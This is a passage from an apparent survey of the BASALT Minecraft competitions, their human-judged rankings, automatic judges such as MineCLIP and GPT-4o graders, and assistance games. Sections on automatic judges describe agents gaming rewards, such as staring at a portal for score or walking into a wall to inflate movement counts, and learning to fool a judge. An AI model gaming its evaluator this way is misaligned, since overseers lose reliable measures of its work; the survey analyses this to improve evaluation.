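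By default, the package adds a little uncertainty before every game because a player's skill can change over time. A recorded agent's skill does not change, so researchers can turn this increase off. With the other settings at their defaults, a new agent would then need a little over 100 comparisons per task to reduce its uncertainty to 0.7, if its opponents' ratings are well established and close to its own. At $3.75 per comparison, four tasks would cost about $1,600, roughly a tenth of the cost of the 2022 evaluation.

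The stored ratings come from the 2022 judges, while the new agent's rating also depends on the new judges. If the new judges care more about style, for instance, an agent that builds attractive houses will rank higher than it would have in 2022. Researchers can check for this by having the new judges repeat some of the old comparisons. Adding an agent also changes the mean and standard deviation in the normalisation formula, so every agent's normalised score shifts slightly. Scores from two papers that each add a different agent to the stored 17 are therefore not directly comparable.

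BEDD will also become less useful as agents improve. The two human experts have far higher ratings than any of the 2022 agents, with nothing in between. A new agent that always beats the old agents and always loses to the experts belongs in this gap, but more comparisons with either group would reveal little about where in the gap it falls. To rank several such agents, researchers would have to compare them with one another. Both experts also co-authored BEDD, so an agent that matches them has reached the level of two experienced players, not of people in general.

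## What the BASALT competitions found

The judges' comparisons produced one leaderboard in 2021 and another in 2022. Entrants could use almost any method, so the results can also be used to compare different ways of giving an agent human knowledge.

### The 2021 ranking

The table shows the normalised 2021 scores of the top four teams and the organisers' behaviour-cloning baseline. A score of 0 is the average of all eleven agents.

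| Team | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Baseline | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

KAIROS won because of its MakeWaterfall score. Its scores on the other three tasks average −0.05, slightly better than the baseline's −0.14. Without MakeWaterfall, obsidian would have won with an average of 0.74 and KAIROS would have come fourth.

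Each of the top three teams led on a different task, which Shah and colleagues take as a sign that the tasks test different abilities. None of the teams made much progress on the house-building task. Even on FindCave, meant to be the easiest task, the best agents succeeded far less often than people.

### How the top three agents worked

Team KAIROS split each task into steps and wrote a state machine, a program that selects the next step. The program relied on a network that sorted each camera image into one of twelve classes, such as caves, mountains or animals. The team trained the network on about 82,000 images labelled by people. The program also estimated the agent's position from its own actions. At Minecraft's walking speed of 4.317 metres per second, for example, the agent should move about 0.22 metres in each timestep of 0.05 seconds. The estimate is wrong if something blocks the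 agent.

The agent learned to walk to useful places, such as a good spot for a waterfall, by imitating the movements in the demonstrations. A human expert scripted the behaviour that the agent could not learn from them. In FindCave, for instance, the script made the agent throw a snowball to end the attempt once the classifier indicated with high confidence that the agent was in a cave. The title of the team's paper, *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks in Minecraft* (2021), refers to both methods.

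Scripting probably explains the waterfall score. An agent trained by behaviour cloning struggles to learn when to pour the water because demonstrators do it so rarely, but a script can do it every time. But a script depends on the program that triggers it. KAIROS had a script for stopping in a cave and did no better than the baseline on FindCave. Judges also chose KAIROS as the most human-like agent in a separate set of comparisons, despite its scripts.

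The obsidian team used the same algorithm for all four tasks and no human data except the demonstrations supplied. The algorithm, inverse Q-learning (IQ-Learn), looks for a reward that would explain what the demonstrators did. It trains a network, Q(s, a), to estimate the long-term value of taking action a in situation s. Both the policy and the reward follow from Q:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a′), summed over all actions a′

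r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose an agent on a hillside can pour its water, with Q = 2, or walk on, with Q = 0. Then V is 2.13, and the agent pours with probability 0.88. If pouring leads to a situation with V = 1 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward for pouring is 2 − 0.99 × 1 = 1.01.

Behaviour cloning learns only which action a person would take, whereas IQ-Learn also considers where the action leads. The obsidian agent trained on its own attempts as well as the demonstrations, so it got some practice in situations the demonstrators never encountered.

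The agent also had a memory, which helped a lot on MakeWaterfall. With memory, it learned to stay near the waterfall it had made and end the attempt instead of wandering off. Memory also helped it swim, which requires repeating an action for many timesteps. To stop the agent from quitting too early, the team let it end an attempt only when the policy gave that action a high enough probability.

NotYourRL planned to learn from comparisons as well as demonstrations. The team first trained a Q-network to imitate the demonstrators. It then trained a reward model on comparisons between short clips, trained the Q-network on the model's rewards, collected new attempts and repeated the process. But the team had no time to collect human judgements, so a program labelled the clips using three rules:

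- A clip of a person is better than a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent is better than a clip of random play.
- A clip from later in an attempt is better than an earlier one.

The reward model predicted these labels with over 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks, yet training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent. The team suggests that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. A model could reach this accuracy just by recognising human play. If, for illustration, 70 percent of the pairs compared a person with an agent, a model that got all of these right and guessed on the rest would score about 85 percent without being able to recognise a waterfall. It would reward the agent for moving smoothly, whether or not the agent was making progress.

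NotYourRL left the reward model out of its final entry and submitted the Q-network trained by imitation. The organisers still gave the team the prize for the most creative research. According to Shah and colleagues, none of the top teams used online human feedback, in which people respond while the agent is training. Their agents instead learned from demonstrations and labelled images, and relied on scripts for the rest.

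### VPT and the 2022 ranking

In 2022, entrants could start from VPT (Video PreTraining), a model that could already move around Minecraft. There are many hours of Minecraft video online, but they don't record which keys the player pressed. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to play while software recorded their actions, and trained a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. OpenAI then used this network to label the online videos and trained VPT on them by behaviour cloning. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the data at about 2,000 hours of contractor play and 70,000 hours of online video.

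*Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024) describes how VPT chooses an action. The model converts each image into 1,024 numbers and passes them through four transformer blocks, which are network layers that combine information from different moments. Each block can use the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. The model then produces separate outputs for the keyboard and mouse actions.

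The organisers' 2022 baseline was VPT fine-tuned on the BASALT demonstrations. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that the baseline's short memory hindered longer plans in the waterfall, animal pen and house tasks. Waterfall demonstrations last 84 seconds on average, so by the time the agent should take the picture, it may no longer have a direct record of pouring the water.

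The table gives the normalised 2022 scores of some of the agents.

| Agent | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human expert 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
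| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

These figures come from the leaderboard published by Milani and colleagues. Their text gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, which matches neither the average of its four scores nor their sum, 2.91. They also count eleven teams above the baseline, but the leaderboard shows only eight.

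### Detectors and scripts

GoUp noticed that an agent could approach every task by walking around, looking for a target and then doing the job. The team trained VPT further on the FindCave demonstrations and used it for the walking. To find the targets, it trained networks on images its members had labelled by hand: 10,000 for caves and holes, 4,000 for animals, 10,000 for flat ground and 1,750 for mountain tops. A state machine controlled when the agent switched from searching to a script.

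To build a house, the agent walked until a network classified the ground as flat. A script then checked this by taking a few actions and comparing the images before and after. If the ground was uneven, the agent dug or placed blocks to level it, and if that failed, it moved on. Once the agent had a site, other scripts built the pillars, walls and door. Between steps, the agent used the straight lines in the image to correct the direction it was facing. The scripts used only what was on the screen, as the rules required.

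GoUp's lead came almost entirely from the waterfall and house tasks. On the other two, GoUp averaged 0.30 and UniTeam 0.29. The designers had expected the house task to be the hardest, but it was one of the easiest for gaining a large lead if a team was willing to write the building sequence by hand.

### Copying from similar moments

UniTeam's agent copied what a person had done in a similar situation. The team ran the demonstrations through VPT and stored the numbers it produced for each moment. During an attempt, the agent ran its current view through VPT too and searched for the recorded moment with the smallest sum of absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. It then copied the player's next actions, one timestep at a time, and kept comparing the two situations. It searched again when they became too different or after 128 timesteps.

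Copying a few seconds of a recorded player's actions works as long as they suit the agent's surroundings, which may explain why UniTeam did best on FindCave. Building requires more precision. If the agent stands one block further from a wall than the recorded player did, the copied actions will put the next block in the wrong place.

Malato and colleagues, who included members of UniTeam, later tested the method using only 100 of the 5,466 cave demonstrations. Preparing the search agent took 32 minutes, while training three sizes of VPT on the same demonstrations took 108 to 212 minutes. The search agent found a cave in 43 percent of attempts, compared with 24 to 33 percent for the VPT agents.

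A trained cave classifier, rather than human judges, scored these attempts. An attempt succeeded if the classifier labelled every frame as cave for five seconds in a row. The agents could not end an attempt themselves, so the test did not cover whether they knew when to stop. With 60 attempts per agent, the 10-point lead over the best VPT agent has a standard error of about 9 points. The result is encouraging for a method that takes so few resources, but it does not show that the method finds caves more often than the best VPT agent.

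To handle rare but important actions, the third-placed team, voggite, improved behaviour cloning by giving more weight to rare actions. It also wrote rules for actions that should change what the agent does next. For example, after pouring the water, the agent should start climbing down to take the picture. Voggite had the second-best waterfall score among the teams.

### What GoUp's waterfalls were like

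In BEDD, Milani and colleagues use the judges' answers about particular features of each attempt to compare GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline, the random agent and the two experts. GoUp made waterfalls at a rate closer to the experts', but it did badly on every other waterfall question, including those about the location and the picture.

One would expect this from GoUp's design. Pouring water is a fixed sequence of actions that a programmer can script. Choosing a beautiful place and a good view requires judgement that the benchmark's designers thought nobody could put into code, and GoUp's network for recognising mountain tops was a crude substitute for it. GoUp would have scored close to human level on a benchmark that only checked for a waterfall. In the overall comparisons, it scored 1.21 on this task, while the experts scored 1.94 and 2.42.

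On FindCave, GoUp was reasonably good at searching and at reaching areas likely to have caves, but it struggled to find the caves. Milani and colleagues suggest that its cave detector was the weak point. A team could use this detail, which the overall ranking omits, to decide what to fix. The evidence is fairly thin, because the analysis covers 394 comparisons across six agents and four tasks, so each agent has only about 33 answers per task on average.

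### Learning from feedback or engineering for Minecraft?

The organisers wanted to encourage learning from human feedback, but the judges saw only recordings and could not tell whether an agent had learned to build a wall or followed a script. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that competitors can usually find a way to rank highly without following a competition's intent. Organisers can ban certain methods, as MineRL Diamond did, but they then have to check compliance and keep explaining what is banned. The BASALT organisers instead allowed any method and offered separate prizes for research. The top three teams received $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000, and five advisors each awarded $1,000 to the approach they found most valuable as research. UniTeam and KABasalt each received two of these research prizes, and KAIROS received one.

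KAIROS won in 2021 with scripts, but in 2022 it relied on human feedback, as the competition intended. During training, people watched pairs of videos of the agent and chose the better attempt. A reward model built on VPT learned to predict their choices. The team then trained the agent both to imitate the demonstrations, using IQ-Learn, and to earn the predicted reward. Penalties kept the agent close to the demonstrations and prevented sudden changes in its policy. KAIROS came ninth of the eleven teams on the leaderboard. KABasalt, which also aimed to train a reward model from preferences, came last. It spent much of its effort making VPT work with existing reinforcement learning software.

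These results do not show that learning from preferences is a bad method. Both teams scored within 0.06 of the baseline, which is too close to conclude that preferences made their agents worse. The leaderboard has no version of the KAIROS agent trained without preferences, so it can't show how much preferences contributed. Retraining also allowed only ten hours of feedback, or two and a half hours per task. If each comparison took 30 seconds (an invented figure), an agent would have 300 comparisons from which to learn what makes a good house.

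GoUp also relied on human information. Its team labelled over 25,000 images, and a script is another way for people to tell an agent what to do. However, the competition was meant to find methods that would transfer to real tasks. GoUp's image detectors might transfer with new labels, but its script for building pillars and walls is of little use outside Minecraft.

The ranking therefore measures how well a team can get an agent to do four known tasks by any permitted means. Skill at learning from people helps, but so does skill at programming for Minecraft, and the ranking does not separate the two. The obsidian agent is the best evidence that general methods can compete, since it came within 0.06 of first place in 2021 with the same algorithm on every task. A clearer test would make scripts for the old tasks useless by revealing some tasks, with demonstrations and feedback for them, only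 after teams had submitted their training code. Organisers could also run each agent with and without its human feedback and report the difference.

### Results since the competitions

Newer agents have made progress on two of the four tasks. In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues published Mirror, which learns from videos of people playing Minecraft without a record of which keys they pressed. Its video planner is a large video-generation model that the researchers trained on Minecraft play and then on the BASALT demonstrations. Given what the agent has just seen, the planner generates the next 1.6 seconds of video, showing what a person would do. A second network predicts which actions would produce that video, and the agent carries them out.

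The guesses are poor at first, but every attempt shows which actions led to which images, and the second network learns from these examples. The method can also get around the problem of rare actions. If the planner shows water pouring from the bucket and the agent does something else, the planner starts from the new situation and can generate pouring again. The agent adds random variation to its actions, so it eventually presses the right button, and the network can learn from that success. This stage took five hours of gameplay.

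Ryu and colleagues compared Mirror with earlier agents on 11 world seeds from the 2022 competition. They used recordings from the competition for the agents that had entered it. The table gives success rates for some of the agents. With 11 seeds, each success adds about 9 percentage points to an agent's rate.

| Agent | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
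| Mirror, with recorded human actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VPT trained on demonstrations | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Mirror found caves more often than any rival, but it led UniTeam by only two worlds out of 11. It also matched GoUp on the waterfall task without using a script. GoUp sometimes poured the water and then froze underwater, while Mirror swam out. According to the paper's abstract, Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered knowledge of the tasks, but this is true only for FindCave. Across all four tasks, GoUp succeeded in 20 of 44 attempts and Mirror in 13.

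The researchers scored the attempts by their own criteria. They report no comparisons by human judges, although BEDD's rules require such comparisons for a final evaluation. An agent passed FindCave by entering a cave or ravine, whereas the original task also requires it to end the attempt there. It passed MakeWaterfall if it placed the water and had the waterfall in view at the end, regardless of how good the result looked. For Mirror, running out of time counted as taking the picture.

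GoUp's house scores show that such criteria can leave out a lot. Ryu and colleagues counted GoUp as successful 91 percent of the time, close to the human rate of 100 percent, but the judges in 2022 gave its houses a score of 1.11, less than half of either expert's score. We therefore can't infer from Mirror's success rates how people would rank it against the earlier agents.

None of the learned agents in this comparison, including four models that combine vision and language to play Minecraft, completed the animal pen or the house. Zero successes in 11 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24 percent. All the agents were built or trained for Minecraft, so the results don't show how well a recent general-purpose model would do.

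## Automatic judges in place of people

Human judges are too slow and expensive to use throughout an agent's development. The 2022 BASALT evaluation took months and cost about $870 per agent, so no team could have repeated it after every change to its code. A program that grades recordings could test each new version, or even each attempt during training. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared such a program with human graders on 30 recordings of Minecraft play. The program cost about an eighth as much and took about a fifth of the time.

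An automatic judge is itself a reward function, and Shah and colleagues chose the BASALT tasks because they expected that nobody could write a reliable one. An imperfect judge can still be useful if its scores usually match people's judgements. But an agent trained on those scores learns to do whatever scores highly, including things the judge scores highly by mistake. A judge that matched people's judgements on recordings made before this training may therefore not match them afterwards.

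### Simulated comparisons

For a task that already has a reward, a program can imitate a person who compares two recordings. The formula that Shah and colleagues suggested to BASALT entrants, known as the Boltzmann model, makes the recording with more reward the likelier choice. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, added human-like faults to this model to test methods that learn from comparisons. To make a simulated teacher short-sighted, they replaced each clip's total reward with a weighted sum:

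R = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t

Here r_t is the reward at timestep t and H is the length of the clip. If γ is below 1, the teacher gives more weight to the end of the clip.

Suppose each clip lasts ten timesteps. The agent earns 4 points at the first timestep of clip 1 and 2 points at the last timestep of clip 2. If β, the teacher's consistency, and γ are both 1, the teacher prefers clip 1 with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or 0.88. Lowering γ to 0.9 makes the teacher short-sighted. The early points then count for only 4 × 0.9⁹, or 1.55, so the probability falls to 0.39 and the teacher usually picks the worse clip.

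Other simulated teachers give the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, call a tie when the rewards are close, or skip a pair when neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour. Lee and colleagues used them to train agents on two walking tasks and two tasks with a robot arm. They scored each agent by dividing its true reward by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. The two learning methods they tested did fairly well when the teacher answered correctly but often poorly when it made errors. On a difficult walking task, a teacher that could call ties or skip pairs was more useful than one that always picked the clip with the higher reward.

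These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they don't measure agreement with people. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each fault alone may not match real human behaviour. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers, but if real judges all overlook the same damage to a village, more answers will reinforce the error. The formula also needs a reward to start from, so it can't be used to judge which of two houses is better.

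### Counting clicks and key presses

Simple counts can measure an agent's behaviour without a reward function. In BEDD, Milani and colleagues roughly measure distance travelled by counting the timesteps with a movement key pressed, and blocks placed by counting right mouse clicks. Human players made about 180 right clicks per attempt at the house task and between 20 and 40 at the waterfall and animal pen tasks. The time an agent takes can also be compared with the human average.

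Such counts are most useful for detecting failure. An agent that never moves probably won't find a cave, and one that places no blocks can't have built a house. A normal count is much weaker evidence of success, because a heap of 180 blocks and a house of 180 blocks give the same count. The figures describe what human demonstrators did, so they don't show whether the counts match judges' verdicts.

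Milani and colleagues suggest monitoring the counts during training but warn against optimising them, because an agent can easily exploit them. For example, it could record the maximum movement in FindCave by walking into a wall for three minutes.

### Matching video to words

A more flexible judge compares what happens in a video with a written description of the task. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a collection of over 3,000 Minecraft tasks, includes 1,560 "creative" tasks, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, that have no simple test of success. To judge attempts at these tasks, Fan, Wang and colleagues trained a model, MineCLIP, on 640,000 short YouTube clips of Minecraft and the words spoken in them. MineCLIP converts a description into one list of numbers and 16 video frames into another. Training makes the lists similar when the words and the clip belong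 together and different when they do not, so their similarity can be used to score how well a video fits a task.

The researchers judge a whole recording by averaging its scores, and count it as a success if the average is above a threshold. They set the threshold by sorting the averages into two clusters and taking the midpoint between the clusters' centres.

They measured agreement with people using the F1 score, which is

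F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of successes that the judge passes, FP is the number of failures it passes, and FN is the number of successes it fails. The table gives F1 as a percentage for the version of MineCLIP that accounts for frame order. For each of the first four tasks, people picked out 100 successful and 100 failed attempts. For each of the other five, they labelled 50 YouTube clips, which the researchers tested against a set of negative examples.

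| Task | F1 |
|---|---|
| Find an ocean | 100.0 |
| Dig a hole | 99.4 |
| Find a Nether portal | 98.7 |
| Lay a carpet | 97.4 |
| Ride a minecart | 95.9 |
| Build a fence | 91.4 |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0 |
| Build a farm | 78.7 |
| Build a house | 63.7 |

The easiest tasks can be judged largely by what is in view. An ordinary image model that had not trained on Minecraft scored 98.4 on finding an ocean, probably because Minecraft's oceans look like real ones. MineCLIP scored lowest on the house task, the closest to BASALT's hardest one. If that task had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a judge that passed every video would score 66.7, higher than MineCLIP did. A second version of MineCLIP, which ignores the order of the frames, scored only 37.4 on it. Fan and colleagues describe the agreement on the harder tasks as generally positive but imperfect, and still consider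 human judgement an important alternative.

Even the high scores can mislead, because half the recordings in those tests were successes. A judge that passes 97 of 100 successes and 2 of 100 failures has an F1 of 97.5. If the same judge grades 10,000 attempts by an agent that succeeds 1 percent of the time, it would pass 97 of the 100 successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures. The agent's measured success rate would be almost 3 percent, and two thirds of its apparent successes would be failures.

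### When the judge is also the reward

Fan and colleagues also used MineCLIP to train agents. For the four simple tasks in the table, they used it as the only reward and then to judge whether the trained agents had succeeded. By this measure, the agents laid carpets in 97.6 percent of attempts and dug holes in 91.6 percent. Those figures could be accurate, but they could also include attempts in which the agent had learned to get a high MineCLIP score without completing the task.

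The researchers saw a problem of this kind during development. When they used the raw score as the reward at every timestep, an agent looking for a portal could learn to stare at it without going closer. If the sight of a portal scores 0.6 (an invented number), staring at it for 100 timesteps earns 60 points. They therefore rewarded the change in the score:

r_t = P_t − P_(t−1)

These rewards sum to the last score minus the first over an attempt, so an agent earns nothing extra by staring for longer. If it moves closer and raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9, it earns another 0.3.

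This solution did not work everywhere. Agents trained on the change in score milked a cow in 7.6 percent of attempts, compared with 64.5 percent for agents trained on a version of the direct score. For hunting a cow, the success rates were 0 and 83.5 percent. The designers therefore had to choose the reward according to whether the target moved, although a general judge was supposed to make such adjustments unnecessary. The final verdict also depends on an average over the recording. If that average uses the raw scores, an agent that stares at a portal for most of an attempt could still pass.

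*Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) shows why the choice of judge matters when comparing two rewards. The paper introduces CLIP4MC, an alternative to MineCLIP, and tests agents trained with each of them on digging a hole. The agent trained with MineCLIP had the higher average MineCLIP score. It may have dug better holes, or it may only have learned to score well on MineCLIP. People, or a judge that neither agent had trained with, could determine which explanation is right.

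### Telling people from machines

Another kind of judge is a classifier trained to recognise human play. Nobody has to label the recordings by hand, because researchers already know which ones came from people. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) tried this with a commercial 3D video game where the player runs to one of 16 targets. They trained six types of classifier on 100 recordings of people and 198 recordings of agents. Given two new videos, each classifier chose the one it rated more likely to show a person.

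To check the classifiers, the researchers asked 60 people to make the same choice. Two groups of 30 each watched a different set of ten pairs of videos, six with a human and an agent and four with two different agents. In the human-agent pairs, individual judges identified the human 84 percent of the time in one set and 77 percent in the other, and the majority was right about every pair.

The best two classifiers agreed with the majority on 85 percent of the human-agent pairs. On the agent-agent pairs, they agreed only 47.5 and 40 percent of the time, and none of the six did better than 52.5 percent. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Eight pairs are too few to measure the classifiers' ability precisely, but the results give no sign that they could tell which agent seemed more human.

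The task was harder for people too, but most still preferred the agent that received a coarse depth image as well as its position and the direction of the target. On average, 78 percent of judges in one set and 62 percent in the other preferred it. The classifiers had learned to separate people from agents, and the features that do this may be useless for comparing two agents. For example, both agents could turn only by fixed angles of 30, 45 or 90 degrees, while people steered with a mouse. A classifier that relied on these angles could identify either agent as artificial but couldn't predict which one people prefer.

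The two best classifiers saw only the player's position at each moment, not the video that the human judges watched. Classifiers given the video agreed with people less often, probably because they had memorised details of the training recordings. An automatic judge can therefore agree with people without using the same evidence, and this agreement may disappear when the agents change.

Devlin and colleagues recommend against using their classifiers as a reward, because agents can learn to exploit a fixed classifier. NotYourRL trained a reward model on similar labels for BASALT, but it did not visibly improve their agent.

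### Why close cases matter most

A test with mostly easy pairs can hide a judge's failure on hard ones. Suppose a test had nine human-agent pairs for every agent-agent pair. A classifier that agreed with people on 85 percent of the human-agent pairs and 47.5 percent of the agent-agent pairs would agree with them 81 percent of the time overall. It still could not reliably rank the agents, because their order depends entirely on the agent-agent pairs, where it does no better than chance. The human-agent pairs only help place the human players at the top, where they are already known to belong.

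If an automatic judge has a consistent bias, more comparisons make its ranking look more reliable without correcting the bias. Suppose people prefer agent A to agent B in 55 percent of comparisons, but a judge biased toward smooth movement picks B in 55 percent. After 1,000 independent comparisons, the judge will almost certainly rank B first.

This problem is worse during development, when developers compare successive versions of an agent that usually differ only a little. A judge meant for this use therefore has to be tested on pairs of agents that are similar in quality.

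### Grading against written criteria

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can grade a recording without training on the task. *MCU* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade Minecraft recordings. The benchmark has 3,452 basic tasks, such as mining stone or decorating a cave, and can combine them into longer ones. GPT-4o first writes criteria for each task under six headings: task progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creativity. It then receives the criteria and every 30th frame of the recording, which is one frame every 1.5 seconds. For each heading, it looks for evidence in the frames and gives one of five grades from "very poor" (0) to "excellent" (1). In early experiments, grading worked less well without the criteria.

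Zheng and colleagues collected 500 recordings of people and agents on 60 tasks, and 20 experienced Minecraft players judged samples of them. When comparing two recordings of the same task, a player could choose either one, call a tie or say that both were bad. The researchers kept the 236 pairs with a clear winner and checked whether the automatic judge gave the winner the higher score. The table shows the F1 scores.

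| Type of task | GPT-4o | MineCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 100 | 11 |
| Exploration | 100 | 0 |
| Building | 85 | 45 |
| Mining | 73 | 73 |
| Crafting | 62 | 44 |
| Average | 84.0 | 34.6 |

GPT-4o was a much better judge than MineCLIP overall. It did worst on crafting tasks, where success can depend on small details on the screen. Two smaller open models did better than GPT-4o on crafting tasks, scoring 80 and 73, so the best judge depends on the task.

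F1 is an odd measure for a choice between two recordings, because it can depend on which one is labelled A. If only "A is better" counts as a positive answer, a judge that always chose B would score 0 even if B was better half the time. This may be why MineCLIP got 0 on exploration, where guessing should have scored about 50. The share of pairs judged correctly would have been easier to interpret.

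The 91.5 percent alignment with human ratings claimed in the paper's abstract is the average F1 over the six headings, with scores from 84 for task progress to 100 for creativity. It covers only pairs with a clear winner, and leaving out ties makes the test easier. BASALT's human judges often called draws, and an automatic judge tested only on clear winners may find large differences where people see none.

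Zheng and colleagues also had people grade single recordings, which avoids this problem. Across 227 ratings, GPT-4o's grades correlated with human grades at 0.78 for task progress and 0.63 for creativity, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlations between two people grading the same recording were 0.83 and 0.69. GPT-4o therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, which is the best evidence for an automatic judge in any of these studies. But the recordings included both human players and weak agents, and such a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to get.

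The benchmark's results for making a waterfall show how small the differences between agents can be. Over 30 attempts each, the average grades for task progress were 0.25 and 0.20 for two versions of VPT, 0.15 for GROOT and 0.05 for STEVE-1. If GPT-4o had graded six of the second VPT agent's attempts one step higher, the two VPT agents would have tied. The order is also strange, because the VPT agents were never told to make a waterfall, while GROOT received a video of the task and STEVE-1 received written instructions. The VPT agents may tend to pour water anyway, or GPT-4o may have given them credit for something that only looked like progress. A person could probably tell which by watching the recordings.

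GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well detect more. A better model would still need testing on ties, on similar agents and on agents trained with its grades. The last test matters in practice because the MCU software lets developers use the grades as a reward for reinforcement learning.

Milani and colleagues want automatic judges to give developers quick feedback, and hope researchers will use BEDD's stored human judgements to build them. They still require human judges for the final evaluation. Developers could also show people a sample of the recordings that the automatic judge graded highest, since these are the most likely to reveal whether an agent has learned to fool the judge.

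## Assistants that must work out what a person wants

In their 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues saw the four BASALT tasks as a first step toward agents that could join a public Minecraft server, infer what large project the players were working on, and help with it while following the server's customs. Such an agent would not know its partners' habits or goal in advance.

### The assistance game

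The assistance game models this problem with one person and one assistant. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, researchers introduced it in 2014 and 2016 under the names "hidden-goal MDP" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The game starts by drawing a first state s₁ and a goal θ from a fixed probability distribution. The person can see θ, but the assistant cannot. At each timestep t, the two players act at the same time:

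- The person chooses an action aᴴ with probability π_H(aᴴ | s, θ), which depends on the current state and the goal.
- The assistant chooses an action aᴿ with probability π_R(aᴿ | h), where h is the history of all states and actions so far.
- Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

The pair's score is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting less if γ is below 1:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, aᴴ_t, aᴿ_t; θ)]

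θ can be anything that defines the goal, such as the plan of a house or the tests that a program has to pass. The assistant needs the history because the person's actions depend on θ and are therefore evidence about it. If the person's policy is fixed, the assistant faces a single-player problem with hidden information, and its best response is the policy with the highest J.

The model is simpler than a public server in at least two ways. It has only one person, whereas players on a server may want different things. The person in the model also knows the goal exactly and never changes it.

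### Acting on a guess or waiting

Suppose a person is building a wall with a gap in it, and the assistant has time to place one block. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The person may want the gap filled or kept as a window, and the assistant puts the probability that they want it filled at 40 percent. A correct block earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and doing nothing earns 0, so placing the block now has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

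The assistant could instead wait one timestep and watch. Suppose people who want a solid wall put their next block right beside the gap 80 percent of the time, while people who want a window do so 20 percent of the time. If the person places a block there, the probability that they want the gap filled rises to

0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73

and filling the gap now has an expected reward of 0.45. If they do something else, the probability falls to 0.14 and the assistant should leave the gap alone. The person places the informative block 44 percent of the time, so waiting has an expected reward of 0.44 × 0.45, or 0.2.

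If q is the assistant's initial probability, guessing at once earns 2q − 1, and waiting for the evidence earns 0.8q − 0.2(1 − q), or q − 0.2. Waiting is therefore best when q is between 0.2 and 0.8. Above 0.8, the assistant would fill the gap whatever the person did next, so it has no reason to wait.

### The house-building game

Laidlaw and colleagues created the Minecraft Building Assistance Game to test assistants on more realistic goals. Earlier studies of assistance games had used fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting a particular kind of gemstone. In the Minecraft game, θ is the plan of a house, and there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each containing air or one of nine types of block. Players can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. This gives over 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment.

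Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of blocks that the players still have to place or break to turn the state s into the planned house. If their actions lead to the state s′, the reward is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

so a correct action earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but its text makes clear that correct actions earn points.)

The game is easier than it sounds from the number of possible plans, because most arrangements of blocks look nothing like a house. The plans come from houses that people built for an earlier dataset, and an assistant that has practised on many of them can often guess the rest of a wall from its first few blocks. It can also do some useful work, such as digging the foundation, before it knows much about the plan, but it needs much more specific information to add decorations.

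Unlike a BASALT task, this game has a reward function that a program can compute. The assistant can't see the plan while it plays, but the training algorithm can use the plan to score every practice game exactly. The game therefore tests whether an assistant can discover a hidden goal, but only one that somebody has been able to write down.

### Planning without seeing the plan

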